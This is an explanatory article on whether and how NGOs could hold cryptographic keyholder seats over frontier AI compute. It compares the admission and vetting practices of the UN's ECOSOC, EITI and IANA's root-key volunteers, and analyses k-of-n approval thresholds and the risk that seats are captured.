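# Which NGOs qualify for keyholder seats over frontier AI compute

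## What is a keyholder seat over AI compute, and why give one to an NGO?

A keyholder seat over AI compute is a proposed share in the control of the computers that train and run the most advanced artificial intelligence. The holder has a cryptographic key, a secret number used to sign digital messages so that others can check the signature but not forge it. A large computation would go ahead only after enough keyholders had signed for it, so no government or company could use the machines alone. Nobody has yet built such a system. Most versions of the idea, called multi-party control, give the keys to states, regulators or auditors. Some keys could also go to non-governmental organisations (NGOs), which are non-profit bodies outside the state, but someone would then have to decide which NGOs are independent enough to hold one.

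"Frontier AI compute" is the computing power developers need to train and run the most capable models, and it comes from very large clusters of specialised chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why people who want to govern AI look to the chips first. Chips are physical objects, so they can't be copied the way data, algorithms or a finished model can. A frontier cluster needs thousands of them and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can find it. Its owner can keep users out, and engineers can measure how much computing a job takes. Compute is also concentrated in a few countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites data from the research group Epoch AI that put about three quarters of the computing power in the world's AI clusters in the United States and about 15% in China.

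Frontier training runs may become harder to detect. Frontier-scale data centres use too much power and land to hide from satellites and grid monitoring, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), but newer training methods let developers spread one run over many smaller sites. Ansari's survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. If frontier developers could do the same, they could bypass the keyholders by training outside the large clusters.

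### From request to running chips

Sastry and colleagues describe multi-party control as a way to share the "start switch" for the largest computations through digital "votes" and "vetoes". They call the idea speculative and think only extreme scenarios might justify it. They cite as a precedent the permissive action link, a lock on a nuclear weapon that opens only when several authorised people act together. The lock guards against one person's mistake or bad intent.

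A developer who wants to train a large model, or to run a very large job on a finished one, would submit the workload, meaning the computation it wants the chips to carry out. The keyholders would then receive information about it. It is hard to decide how much they should receive, because they need enough to judge the risk, but some details are trade secrets or private data. Sastry and colleagues therefore want the disclosure very carefully limited. They see some promise in zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that could let a developer prove one fact about a run (that it stays under a compute limit, say) without revealing anything else. Each keyholder would then sign the workload or refuse. In this version, the chips would check the signatures and start only if every keyholder had signed.

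For the last step, the chip itself must be able to stop working when it lacks authorisation. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes one way to do this, using thousands of small circuits, or "security blocks", scattered across each chip. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a random number and sends it to the authoriser, who signs it and returns a licence valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old licence. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, and each operation uses one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the logic it controls, and the chip no longer computes correctly. This works even in a hidden, shielded building, because the chip doesn't need to receive an "off" signal. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.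 Petrie leaves open who the authoriser should be, mentioning domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement, and lists consent from several parties as future work.

Multi-party control is unproven. Ansari rates it "speculative", the lowest grade on a four-point scale, and notes that no prototype exists. Open questions include how to manage the keys, how much delay the signatures would add, what should happen when a keyholder does not answer, and who the signatories should be. Ansari cites an estimate that related hardware controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. If multi-party control took as long, work that began now would not reach wide deployment before 2032.

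### Who would hold the keys

For a scheme within one country, Sastry and colleagues suggest government regulators, independent auditors or an international body as keyholders, but do not list NGOs. They add that keyholders should have an incentive to judge the risk of a run accurately.

Later proposals change both who signs and what a signature covers. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, imagines in his essay *d/acc* (2025) industrial AI chips that keep running only if three major international bodies all sign once a week. At least one of the three must have no military affiliation. The signatures would cover every such chip in the world, so the keyholders could pause the whole industry but could not single out a developer or exempt an army. This comes closer than any other published scheme to reserving an independent seat, though the seat belongs to an international body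 and the essay does not mention giving it to an NGO.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three reports for the British research agency ARIA, proposes that keyholders sign the rules on what an AI chip may compute. A second processor, sealed in a tamper-proof casing beside the chip, would enforce these rules, and a quorum of states would have to sign any change to them. In the simplest configuration, a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must all sign each update. An update expires after perhaps three months, but a majority of approvers can extend the old one, so a single holdout cannot shut everything down. Smaller states could share one approver's seat as a bloc, and the report expects that some multinational companies could have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. It does not name NGOs. Seats go to those with bargaining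 power, and an NGO has no chips to withhold, so the states would have to choose to grant it a seat.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes the most direct call for NGO involvement, and worries that governments could use chip controls against legitimate research, commercial rivals or political opponents. Gomes's paper proposes, among other safeguards, giving civil society organisations formal seats in the oversight structure, with access to the audit logs and the right to challenge decisions before independent review bodies. These seats carry no signing key, so an NGO could contest a decision but could not withhold consent beforehand.

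As of December 2026, there is no known working scheme with NGO keyholders and no known published rule for admitting them, though a proposal outside the research literature may have been overlooked. Evidence on how to choose such an NGO therefore has to come from institutions that already admit NGOs or appoint outside keyholders, such as the volunteers who help guard the internet's root key.

### The power to approve and the power to block

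Unanimity is one case of a k-of-n rule, under which a computation runs once at least k of the n keyholders have signed. Approval takes k holders and blocking takes n − k + 1. With nine keyholders and k set at six, six signatures start the run and four refusals stop it, because only five holders are left to sign. (Aarne and Petrie put the blocking number at n − k, which is one too few because the remaining k holders can still sign.) A higher k makes approval harder and blocking easier. Each holder has a veto when k equals n, while any holder can start a run alone when k is one, so that only a unanimous refusal prevents it. Unless the designers provide for absence, a keyholder who can't respond, whether asleep, understaffed or under arrest, counts as a refusal.

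An NGO's power as a keyholder depends on these numbers. Suppose that three of the nine seats are civil-society seats, reserved for NGOs or their nominees, and that governments and companies hold the other six. Under a 6-of-9 rule, those six can approve anything they agree on without an NGO signature. Under a 7-of-9 rule, they need at least one, so the three NGOs can block a run together, but none can do so alone. Any three companies could also block a run, which the designers may not want. The designers could instead keep k at six and require at least one signature from a civil-society seat, much as *d/acc* reserves a place for a non-military body. These calculations assume that the NGOs vote independently. They change if a seat is captured, meaning that its holder votes as an outside government, company or donor wishes.

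### Why an NGO, and why not

The main argument for NGO seats is that governments and companies may collude. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could seize a state with the help of advanced AI, names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt this. Among its remedies are contracts that let the government and the company each veto especially dangerous projects. These vetoes work while the two sides distrust each other, but if a president and a chief executive want the same project, both will approve it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect the two sides to be close: governments regulate companies on which they also depend for their own operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes. The same paper finds that at most AI laboratories an outsider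 can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. An NGO that sells no chips and wants no contracts has less to gain from colluding, and a key would let it refuse where it can now only object. Forethought would share information with civil society representatives "where possible" but gives them no vote.

However, NGOs are unelected. Voters can remove a government that makes bad decisions as a keyholder, and courts can make a company pay for harm, but an NGO answers only to its board, its donors and sometimes its members. Rosenbacke and colleagues count a power to stop as real control only if its holder is accountable for failing to use it. It is hard to say what an NGO would lose by approving a training run that led to disaster, or by blocking a useful medical model out of excess caution. It may also lack the expertise to judge a training run from a short technical summary, and would then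 either follow the other keyholders or refuse whatever it does not understand. Sastry and colleagues raise an objection that applies to every keyholder. Multi-party control spreads power in one sense, but it could also "concentrate enormous power" in each party that can veto. Well-meant rules that give many stakeholders a veto have blocked desirable progress before, including progress towards the goals the vetoes were meant to serve.

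The objections are strongest against giving a single NGO a veto over every workload. They are weaker if several NGOs share the power to block, and if the keys cover rule changes made every few months, which would leave the NGOs time to hire specialists and publish reasons for each vote. The collusion argument doesn't depend on a lone veto either, but it does require NGOs that are independent of the governments and companies in the other seats. An NGO's own claim to be independent is weak evidence of this.

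### Two ways to choose wrong

The gatekeeper is the body that decides whether an applicant meets the criteria. It can make two kinds of error. A false admission gives a seat to an organisation that depends on a government, a company or a donor, and a false exclusion rejects an independent one.

Wrongly admitting an NGO can do more damage than leaving the civil-society seat empty. In the 7-of-9 example, six colluding governments and companies need one more signature, which a captured NGO would supply but an empty seat would not. The NGO's signature would also let them tell the public that an independent body agreed. Under a unanimous rule, one captured holder can instead block everyone else's work on behalf of a rival state. Wrongly excluding an NGO is harder to notice, because the NGO never votes and nobody sees which requests it would have refused.

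Stricter criteria usually admit fewer unsuitable organisations but reject more suitable ones. A gatekeeper that requires only a registration certificate will admit an organisation that a ministry set up last month. One that bars any organisation with foreign or public money will reject many NGOs whose funders have no say in their positions. A government that wants to control the vote can also cause either error deliberately, by putting forward an organisation it created or by disqualifying a critic under a law that appears to test independence.

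## What criteria do existing bodies use to judge an NGO?

Three institutions have published rules for admitting outsiders to work that governments or technical operators would otherwise do alone. The United Nations Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) decides which NGOs may attend its meetings and speak. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), through which countries publish information about their oil, gas and mining industries, gives NGOs seats on the national groups that oversee it. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) gives volunteers keys to the system that authenticates internet domain names. Only the IANA volunteers hold keys, and they are individuals rather than organizations, so none of the three is an exact precedent for giving an NGO a keyholder seat over compute.

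A criterion can test an NGO's legal registration, finances or competence, whom it represents, or who controls it, meaning who appoints its leaders and can change its positions. Control most directly affects whether a seat is captured, but is the hardest to document.

### United Nations consultative status

Article 71 of the UN Charter allows the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) to consult NGOs. *Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organizations* (1996), better known as ECOSOC resolution 1996/31, sets the terms. An NGO that meets them receives general or special consultative status, or a place on a list called the Roster. General status is for organisations with a large membership spread over many countries. They may propose agenda items and circulate statements of up to 2,000 words. Special status is for organisations with expertise in a few of the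 Council's fields. Their statements to the Council may be up to 500 words. The Roster is for NGOs that can make an occasional useful contribution. None of these organisations can vote, and they have no negotiating role at UN conferences.

The requirements suit a federation of members. An applicant needs a headquarters, an executive officer and a democratically adopted constitution. The constitution must provide for a conference or similar body to set policy, and the executive must answer to that body. Members must have effective control through voting rights or "other appropriate democratic and transparent decision-making processes". The applicant must also have existed for at least two years and have either recognised standing in its field or a representative character. A small expert body can meet that last condition through its standing.

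Under the resolution, an NGO's money should come mainly from national affiliates or individual members. An NGO with other sources of income must justify them to the Council's Committee on NGOs, and any NGO that takes voluntary contributions must disclose the donors and amounts. It must also declare direct or indirect government support and spend it on purposes that fit the UN's aims. The resolution sets no limit on government support. It also doesn't single out companies, so an NGO would disclose a technology company's grant like any other contribution.

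The test for state control depends mainly on who founded the organisation. An organisation counts as non-governmental if no government entity or intergovernmental agreement established it. It may have government-designated members, provided they don't interfere with the free expression of its views. An association that private citizens set up at a ministry's request would pass the founding test, and so would one that a ruling party took over ten years later. The proviso on free expression might exclude them, but interference is hard to prove when the leaders already agree with the government.

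The applicant supplies most of the evidence: its constitution, financial records and list of donors. For a national NGO, the committee also consults the home government, and the NGO may respond to any views the government expresses. The committee's member states decide how strictly to read the documents.

Once admitted, an NGO with general or special status reports on its activities every four years. ECOSOC can suspend its status for up to three years, or withdraw it, on three listed grounds:

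- a pattern of acts contrary to the UN Charter, including "unsubstantiated or politically motivated acts" against member states
- substantiated evidence of influence from the proceeds of crime, such as drug trafficking or money laundering
- no positive or effective contribution to the UN's work in the previous three years.

The list does not include falling under a government's control, but a general clause lets the committee recommend suspending any organisation that no longer meets the entry requirements.

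Rules based on membership can wrongly admit some organisations and wrongly exclude others. A state-sponsored association with 100,000 dues-paying members who elect delegates easily meets them. A research institute with a self-appointing board and two large donors can qualify only through the exceptions, even if it freely criticises governments.

### EITI's requirement of independence

Each country participating in EITI sets up a multi-stakeholder group, with representatives of government, companies and civil society, to approve work plans and oversee the country's disclosures. EITI's guidance note *Establishment and governance of multi-stakeholder groups* (2022) describes this group as the scheme's main decision-making body in each country. The groups aim for consensus, and the note reports that work has sometimes stalled after decisions went ahead without the agreement of all three constituencies.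 The NGOs in a group therefore have something close to a power to block decisions, but it rests on custom and trust, whereas a key would enforce it.

Under Requirement 1.4 of the 2023 Standard, EITI expects the NGOs on a multi-stakeholder group to be "independent of government and/or companies, both operationally and in policy terms". Governments and companies fill the other seats, so the requirement covers everyone the NGOs are there to check.

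The requirement does not define operational or policy independence. On an ordinary reading, an NGO is operationally independent if no ministry or company controls its staff, offices or budget, and independent in policy if neither decides what it argues for. An NGO could have one without the other. For example, it might work from an office lent by a mining company and still criticise that company every week, or it might finance itself but clear each statement with a minister's adviser.

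EITI's *Protocol* on civil-society participation gives assessors five tests, each with questions to consider:

- Expression: can representatives talk about EITI in meetings and in the media without coercion or reprisal, and is there evidence that fear has led them to censor themselves?
- Operation: have laws or officials obstructed their registration, funding, meetings or publications, or restricted basic rights such as freedom of movement?
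- Association: can they consult NGOs outside the group and report back to them?
- Engagement: do they attend meetings and influence decisions, and do they think they have the technical and financial capacity to take part?
- Access to public decision-making: can they use the process to start public debate and campaign on natural resources?

The assessors draw on the group's minutes, documents from NGOs, interviews with the people involved and evidence from independent third parties. They apply the tests when a country asks to join and at periodic reviews, and can also apply them after a specific complaint. The current version dates from 2015, according to the Natural Resource Governance Institute's *EITI Should Do Better to Protect Civic Space*, and protects everyone from civil society who takes part in EITI, including people without a seat on the group.

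Nearly all these questions are about how the state treats NGOs. If the answers are bad, the EITI Board can write to the government, send a mission, or suspend or delist the country. Penalizing the state makes sense if the main danger is a government that bullies its critics. However, an NGO that the government created would do well on every test, because it would register without trouble, speak without fear and attend every meeting. The protocol has no questions about who founded an NGO, who appoints its board or who funds it.

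EITI's guidance covers part of this gap. The 2022 note lists independence and conflicts of interest among the things assessors examine. It also tells groups to keep attendance allowances transparent and to deal with "revolving doors", where a member changes job or organisation mid-term. EITI's *Civil society engagement* accepts that a government may pay for NGOs to travel to meetings but advises those involved to consider the risk to the NGOs' independence. It sets no threshold for how much support is too much.

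The question about self-censorship is useful for a keyholder scheme because an NGO can have clean accounts and an honest board and still vote as a government wishes if its director fears arrest. A gatekeeper that studied only the NGO's constitution and donors would miss this. Neither ECOSOC nor IANA has an equivalent question.

### The volunteers who hold the internet's root keys

The root zone is the top level of the domain name system, which turns website names into network addresses. Digital signatures protect the root zone against forgery, and the chain of signatures starts from a single root key. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the non-profit internet coordinator ICANN, carries out IANA's functions and operates the key, while the company Verisign maintains the root zone. IANA brings in 21 outsiders, called Trusted Community Representatives, to reassure everyone that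 insiders are not misusing the key.

Fourteen of the DNS root zone's 21 keyholders are cryptographic officers, seven for each of two secure sites. Each officer keeps the physical key to a safe deposit box, which holds material needed to activate the device that stores the root key. The other seven keyholders hold smart cards for recovering a backup after a disaster. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) requires three of a site's seven officers to activate the device, and five of the seven recovery holders to rebuild the master key that protects the backup. A compute scheme would use the same kind of k-of-n rule.

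At least three of the 21 therefore attend each signing ceremony. ICANN's *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* (2014) describes ceremonies that last about four hours and take place four times a year. Participants follow a written script in front of cameras and an outside auditor, and ICANN streams the event online. The representatives help unlock the key and attest that the staff followed the script. They do not judge whether a change to the root zone is wise, whereas a compute keyholder would have to judge the request itself.

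IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* lists integrity, objectivity, intelligence and a reputation for sound judgement first. Candidates should understand the domain name system, though strong technical knowledge is not the main factor. They must be willing to serve without pay, and IANA aims for a wide spread of countries and cultures. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 current representatives from 17 countries. Candidates submit a statement of interest. IANA then checks the identity, past employment, references, education and, where the law allows, credit record of those it provisionally selects, and repeats the background check at least every five years.

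The only test of independence is that a representative must not come from an organisation affiliated with managing the root zone, namely PTI, ICANN or Verisign. The original rule, in IANA's *Launch TCR Selection* (2010), also barred affiliates of the US Department of Commerce, through which the US government then supervised IANA's work. IANA had removed that bar by 12 May 2017, when it last revised the criteria. It probably did so when US stewardship ended, since its *Revised DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK* (2016) took effect on 1 October 2016 to reflect that transition. The exact date is unclear because IANA's *Changes to TCR selection process* (2017) lists that year's reforms without mentioning the bar.

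The rule thus covers only organisations with a formal role in running the root. Today, the published criteria do not exclude employees of the Commerce Department, other governments' ministries or large technology companies. That may be reasonable for witnesses to a scripted procedure, but governments and technology companies would have the most to gain from capturing a seat over AI compute.

IANA has also had to decide whether paying for a volunteer's flights makes the volunteer less independent. The representatives have always served unpaid, and at first they also covered all their own costs. ICANN's 2014 review explains that ICANN withheld payment to keep them independent. But this favoured people with money or a generous employer, and an employer who pays for the flights may want something in return. ICANN began covering travel for existing representatives in 2014, and IANA extended this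 to new ones in 2017, because the cost could keep good candidates out.

Thresholds, which require several officers to act together, reduce the need for strict admission rules. IANA's practice statement assumes that 5% of trusted people are dishonest. If each person's honesty is independent, the chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about 0.4%. They would also need the help of staff who control the room and the safes, which reduces the chance of a complete dishonest group to below one in a million. This calculation does not cover a government or company that recruits several officers together.

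The table compares the three standards.

| | ECOSOC: consultative status | EITI: NGO on a national group | IANA: root-key volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Attend and speak, no vote | Share in decisions, usually by consensus | Help unlock the key, witness its use |
| Legal form | Headquarters, constitution, two years' existence | No set form | An individual with verified identity |
| Money | Mainly from members; donors and state support declared | No fixed limit; payments to group members transparent | Unpaid, with optional travel support |
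| Control | Not founded by a government; members control policy | Independent of government and companies in operations and policy | No tie to PTI, ICANN or Verisign |
| Competence | Recognised standing or special expertise | Capacity to carry out duties | Understanding of the domain name system |
| Representativeness | Members, with regional balance across NGOs | Pluralism; contact with wider civil society | Geographic and cultural diversity |
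| Evidence | Applicant's documents, comments from states | Minutes, interviews, third-party reports | Statement of interest, references, background checks |
| Main gap | Later capture; no ceiling on state money | No set proof of independence | Ties to other governments and companies |

### Whom does an unelected NGO represent?

All three bodies want their outsiders to be representative, but in different ways. ECOSOC looks for NGOs whose members control them, EITI for people who answer to a wider group of NGOs, and IANA for a mix of nationalities and backgrounds. The underlying difficulty is that the public doesn't elect NGOs, a point *The Economist* raised in 2000 when it asked, "Who elected Oxfam?"

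Some political theorists don't assume that representatives must be elected. Michael Saward argues that representation can begin with a claim to speak for somebody. Montanaro's *Who Elected Oxfam?* builds on this and adds Andrew Rehfeld's condition that the relevant audience, such as the officials making a decision, must accept the claim. An unelected person or organisation can then be a "self-appointed representative". Montanaro's examples include Martin Luther King and the musician Bono, who lobbied the leaders of rich countries on behalf of Africans living in poverty.

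Montanaro judges such a representative by separating the people it claims to speak for (the claimed constituency) from those who can authorise it and hold it to account (the authorising constituency). Bono claims to speak for poor Africans, but his authorisation comes from the more than seven million members of ONE, which he co-founded. Where the two groups differ, the representative may still do good, but not in a recognisably democratic way. A gatekeeper could therefore check whether an NGO's two constituencies match. An AI-safety NGO might claim to speak for humanity while three donors decide whether it survives, which would make those donors its authorising constituency.

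Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, ask who is entitled to hold the powerful to account. Their "participation" model gives this right to the people a decision affects, while their "delegation" model gives it to those who entrusted the decision-maker with power. Neither model works well for a compute keyholder. A decision on a frontier training run could affect almost anyone, and no NGO has a membership that broad. Accountability to those who grant the power is easier to organise, but they would probably be the governments and companies in the other seats. If they could dismiss an NGO for voting against them, it would not be independent.

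Others doubt that representation is the right standard. Rubenstein, in *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (2014), points out that most international NGOs deny representing anyone. In one survey Rubenstein cites, fewer than 10% claimed to speak for people or NGOs in poorer countries. NGOs also do much other work, such as publishing research and pressing elected officials to keep their promises. When they do represent people, they are often second best, because those people can't punish them for mistakes and local groups may understand the situation better. A good international NGO should therefore sometimes step back, which doesn't fit the role of a representative. Rubenstein concludes that international NGOs exercise "quasi-governmental power" and that the main standard should be whether they misuse it.

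Rubenstein's main example is a provision that two NGOs, ENOUGH and Global Witness, helped to write for a 2010 American law. It required companies to show that minerals in their products had not financed conflict in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Critics warned that mining companies would leave the country and put miners out of work. Congolese civil society organisations later estimated that the provision had seriously harmed 5 to 12 million miners and dependants. ENOUGH disputes that assessment, but Rubenstein finds that the critics' predictions seem largely to have come true. The miners had not chosen the two NGOs and could not remove them.

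Congress still had to pass that provision. Montanaro assumes that self-appointed representatives lack a state's coercive powers and work through publicity, advocacy and persuasion. That assumption fails once an NGO holds a key, because its refusal would count without its having to persuade anyone. Rubenstein's standard therefore suits a keyholder better, since it concerns how the NGO would use its power and who could stop it from misusing that power. A gatekeeper would still need Montanaro's distinction to identify the donors or members whose wishes might steer the NGO's vote. The gatekeeper could drop the demand that an NGO represent the public and instead ask it to show who can change its decisions.

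### From a right to speak to a power to block

Funding disclosure can be enough for ECOSOC because its members can discount what an NGO says once they know who pays for it, and are free to ignore any NGO. A keyholder's signature counts in full no matter who funds the keyholder, so a compute scheme would need to use disclosure as evidence and have a separate rule for rejecting applicants.

A rule for keyholder seats could start from IANA's bar on affiliates, but the bar would have to cover every government and company with a seat, and probably the main AI developers and chipmakers as well. EITI's wording on operations and policy goes beyond employment, so it would also cover an NGO whose staff take instructions from a ministry without having any formal link to it. To apply that wording, whoever vets the NGOs would need evidence that EITI's protocol does not require, such as who appoints the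 board and whether the NGO has ever publicly opposed its largest funder.

Admission criteria must be stricter when fewer captured seats would change the result. In the nine-seat example, six governments and companies collude, and NGOs hold the other three seats. Suppose each NGO has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, the rate IANA assumes for its trusted people. Under a 7-of-9 rule, the six need only one corrupt NGO, and the chance that there is at least one is about 14%. Under an 8-of-9 rule they need two, which lowers the chance to about 0.7% but lets any two keyholders block a run. IANA can use fairly loose criteria because a conspiracy would need so many people, but a compute scheme in which colluders are one signature short of approval would need stricter ones. These estimates also assume that the NGOs are independent, which would not hold if they shared a funder.

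Tests of competence and availability would also apply to compute keyholders, but they would need to be stricter. A willingness to learn is enough for checking that staff follow a script, but not for assessing a training run. IANA may dismiss an officer who attends no ceremony for a year, and it keeps a pool of backups. A compute scheme would need something similar because a keyholder's absence can count as a refusal. ECOSOC's reports, due every four years, would be too infrequent because under Aarne and Petrie's proposal, keyholders would vote on new chip rules roughly every three months, or about 16 times between reports.

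Other ECOSOC criteria make sense only for granting a right to speak. General status favors NGOs with a large international membership because the Council wants to hear major sections of public opinion, and the Council can accredit many NGOs to balance viewpoints. Three seats can't provide that balance, and a large membership doesn't show that an NGO would refuse a government's request. ECOSOC also requires NGOs to support the UN's work, but a keyholder must be free to oppose the institution that seated it. Suspending NGOs for "politically motivated" acts against member states, as ECOSOC can, would be an even worse rule for keyholders, because a government that wanted a training run could describe almost any refusal that way.

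## Who should decide whether an NGO qualifies?

The same criteria can admit or reject an NGO depending on who applies them. A keyholder scheme could leave the decision to a committee of states, to NGOs themselves, to its own staff or to an independent panel. States already decide which NGOs qualify at the UN, and NGOs choose their own representatives at EITI, so both approaches have a track record. Staff play a smaller part in each institution, and the independent panel is still mostly a proposal.

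### A committee of states

The UN Committee on NGOs applies ECOSOC's criteria for consultative status. It has 19 member states, which ECOSOC elects for four years. The committee meets twice a year in New York and makes recommendations that ECOSOC can accept or overturn. The NGO Branch, a small office of UN staff, screens each application first. When the committee reaches an application, the chair reads out the organisation's name and asks for questions or comments. If nobody speaks, the committee recommends consultative status. At the May 2026 opening meeting, the chair proposed one minute for each new application and two for each deferred one (United Nations, 2026).

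Any member can instead ask a question, which staff pass to the NGO. The application then normally waits until a later session, when any member can ask another. An applicant can speak to the committee directly only by sending someone to New York for a question-and-answer hour at the end of the day. If an applicant leaves questions unanswered for more than three sessions, the committee closes its file. Members seldom reject an applicant outright, since they can defer it for years without a vote. Quick admission requires all 19 members to stay silent, which is a 19-of-19 threshold in k-of-n terms.

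Viana David (2025), in *China's Efforts to Block Civil Society Access to the United Nations*, counted these questions for the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), an NGO that helps activists use the UN. China asked 747 between 2020 and 2024, or 18% of the total, and its share reached 28% in 2024. In the nine sessions held in those years, the committee considered 5,332 applications and deferred 2,977. These figures count an NGO again each time its application came back. China contributed to 566 of the deferrals. ISHR campaigns for reform of the committee, and China has tried to interrupt its speakers at the UN Human Rights Council, so it is not a neutral observer. But the UN broadcasts the sessions, so others can check the count.

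The total doesn't show how many questions were improper. More than half of China's questions concerned an applicant's activities, and a fifth concerned its money, both of which the committee may examine. China's questions about Taiwan are better evidence of misuse. They led to 70 deferrals, including those of the Colombian Association of Psychologists and the Madrid Psychoanalysis Association in January 2023, over wording in online articles. Whether a psychologists' association calls Taiwan a province of China reveals nothing about who controls the association.

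The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which works against caste discrimination, had the longest known wait. CIVICUS, a global alliance of NGOs, reports in its article *The UN NGO Committee* that the network's application stalled for 15 years, largely because of India. CIVICUS dates the network's admission to 2022, while Viana David dates it to December 2023.

By 2023, the Database Center for North Korean Human Rights had waited at least six years for admission. That January, China asked it for an update on research involving North Korean refugees. In May, the United States forced a committee vote on admitting the centre and lost ten to four, with four abstentions. In July, ECOSOC overruled the committee and admitted the centre and six other NGOs by 24 votes to 11, with 12 abstentions.

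The UN NGO Committee still commonly defers applications. China and the United States together asked 45% of the questions that led to deferrals in January 2025. A year later the United States asked none, but the backlog persisted. ISHR's *NGO Committee revokes status for accredited groups through gravely concerning process* (2026) reports that the committee approved 62% of 237 new applications and 17% of 381 deferred ones at its first session of 2026. ISHR's *UN NGO Committee resumed session* (2026) reports that in May and June the committee approved 70% of 102 new applications but only 5% of 361 deferred ones, a record low. China, India and Pakistan asked about half of all questions at both sessions.

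If every deferred applicant had the same chance at each session, about half would get in within two years at the January rate, and about a fifth at the May rate. In practice, the most contested applicants would wait longer. In May the committee also closed 49 applications because the NGOs had not replied. Two of those NGOs had answered questions for more than eight years before they stopped.

### The states' defence

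Governments that ask many questions describe them as due diligence. In May 2026, India told the committee that some accredited NGOs were letting outsiders misuse their position, and Algeria pursued allegations that the same people had spoken for different NGOs at the Human Rights Council. China said that NGOs must respect the sovereignty and territorial integrity of member states. In 2024, twelve states from a group that includes China and Russia circulated a paper arguing that wealthy NGOs serve their donors' geopolitical interests and that the UN can't hold NGOs to account. Another 58 states and the European Union rejected that description.

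Some of the suspicion is reasonable, and Western governments act on it too. Viana David counts 78 questions from the United States to applicants with headquarters in China between 2020 and 2024. In May 2026 Britain asked a Hong Kong applicant how it could be a non-profit NGO when the public registry listed it as a private company limited by shares. Any body that awards keyholder seats should ask that too, but it could settle the point with a registry search and a deadline for the reply. The committee's questioning has also failed to keep out some organisations with close ties to the Chinese government, so it wrongly admits some applicants as well as wrongly excluding others.

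The committee can move much faster when it wants to remove an NGO. On 26 January 2026 Algeria accused Il Cenacolo, an Italian group, of making politically motivated statements, and CIRAC, a human rights group in Geneva, of selling UN entry passes. Four days later, members voted 11 to 4 to withdraw Il Cenacolo's status and suspend CIRAC's for a year. CIRAC's reply had arrived that morning in French, and Switzerland had asked for time to translate it but didn't get it. China voted with the majority, although in 2024 it had objected when the United States called votes to admit two NGOs, saying that forcing a vote broke with established practice.

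Only ECOSOC can reverse such decisions, and it needs a state to take up the NGO's case. When the two removals came before it in June 2026, Switzerland complained on behalf of 36 states that neither NGO had received clear written reasons (*Joint Statement at the ECOSOC Management Segment*, 2026). Yet no delegation objected when the chair put the decisions to the meeting, and both passed. Algeria replied that four days was the standard period and that voting guarantees "that no member holds veto power" (United Nations transcript, 2026). However, one member's question can still keep an applicant waiting.

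In a compute scheme, a committee like this would let the governments that hold keys vet the NGOs meant to check them. Simply delaying applications would help these governments less here, because under the 7-of-9 rule the governments and companies still need one NGO's signature. But they could defer their critics' applications and admit the first NGO that seemed likely to sign.

### NGOs choosing their own representatives

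EITI's civil-society constituency nominates five full members and five alternates for its international board every three years. Under EITI's *Constituency Guidelines for Civil Society* (2022), a ten-member Civil Society Advisory Group chooses them. NGO representatives on the national groups select six of the ten, one for each region. The outgoing civil-society board members who aren't seeking another term pick the other four, two from international NGOs and two who are former board members. The advisory group spends about two months screening candidates, reading their references and interviewing them. Its nominees then go to EITI's Members' Meeting for formal election.

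EITI or the NGO that coordinates the constituency can hire an outside facilitator, which must be independent of governments and industry. The facilitator runs the regional votes, convenes the advisory group and publishes a report on the selection, but it doesn't choose the nominees. The Consensus Building Institute, which specialises in mediation, did this work for the 2023 selection. An outside facilitator makes it harder to miscount votes or hide complaints, but it can't do much about criteria that favour insiders.

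EITI's criteria favour people who already know the institution. Candidates should have a record of active engagement in EITI and strong connections to NGO networks. They must also belong to the EITI Association by the time they take their seats, and sitting civil-society board members decide which NGOs' representatives may join it. According to the biographies in Consensus Building Institute's *Selection of Civil Society Representatives on the International EITI Board (2023-2026)* (2023), one of the ten nominees was already on the board and another had just served on the previous advisory group. Three more had held leading posts in Publish What You Pay, the NGO coalition that coordinated the nominations when EITI reviewed these rules in 2018.

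Experience may explain all of this, since few people know the details of mining disclosure. But an outsider who thought the established network too close to its donors would still have trouble getting selected. The problem could be worse for AI compute, because fewer NGOs have the expertise and the judges may well share funders or former employers with the candidates.

Objectors have two weeks to challenge the nominations, though nobody did in 2023. The advisory group rules on challenges to its own choices, but it must publish both the complaint and its answer. Anyone who thinks the constituency broke its own procedures can then take the dispute outside the group of NGOs that made the choice by writing to EITI's International Secretariat, which has three weeks to investigate and report to the board.

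### When governments interfere in the choice

On EITI's national groups, too, NGOs have the right to choose their own representatives. But *Protecting the Cornerstone* (2015) found that in at least seven of the 15 national groups it studied, the government had taken part in selecting NGO representatives in a way that threatened their independence. The study, by MSI Integrity, a non-profit that assesses bodies of this kind, drew on interviews with members of the 15 groups in 2014 and visits to five of the countries.

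Some governments ran the selection or picked the representatives themselves. In Cameroon, the government's handpicked members had been in place since 2007, despite objections from other NGOs. Senegal and Nigeria intervened less directly, by reserving places for trade unions or the media without asking NGOs. Some governments chose an organisation to make the selection, even though it lacked the money, experience or independence to do it well. Groups with this kind of government involvement were more likely to have concerns about their NGO members' independence, effectiveness or legitimacy.

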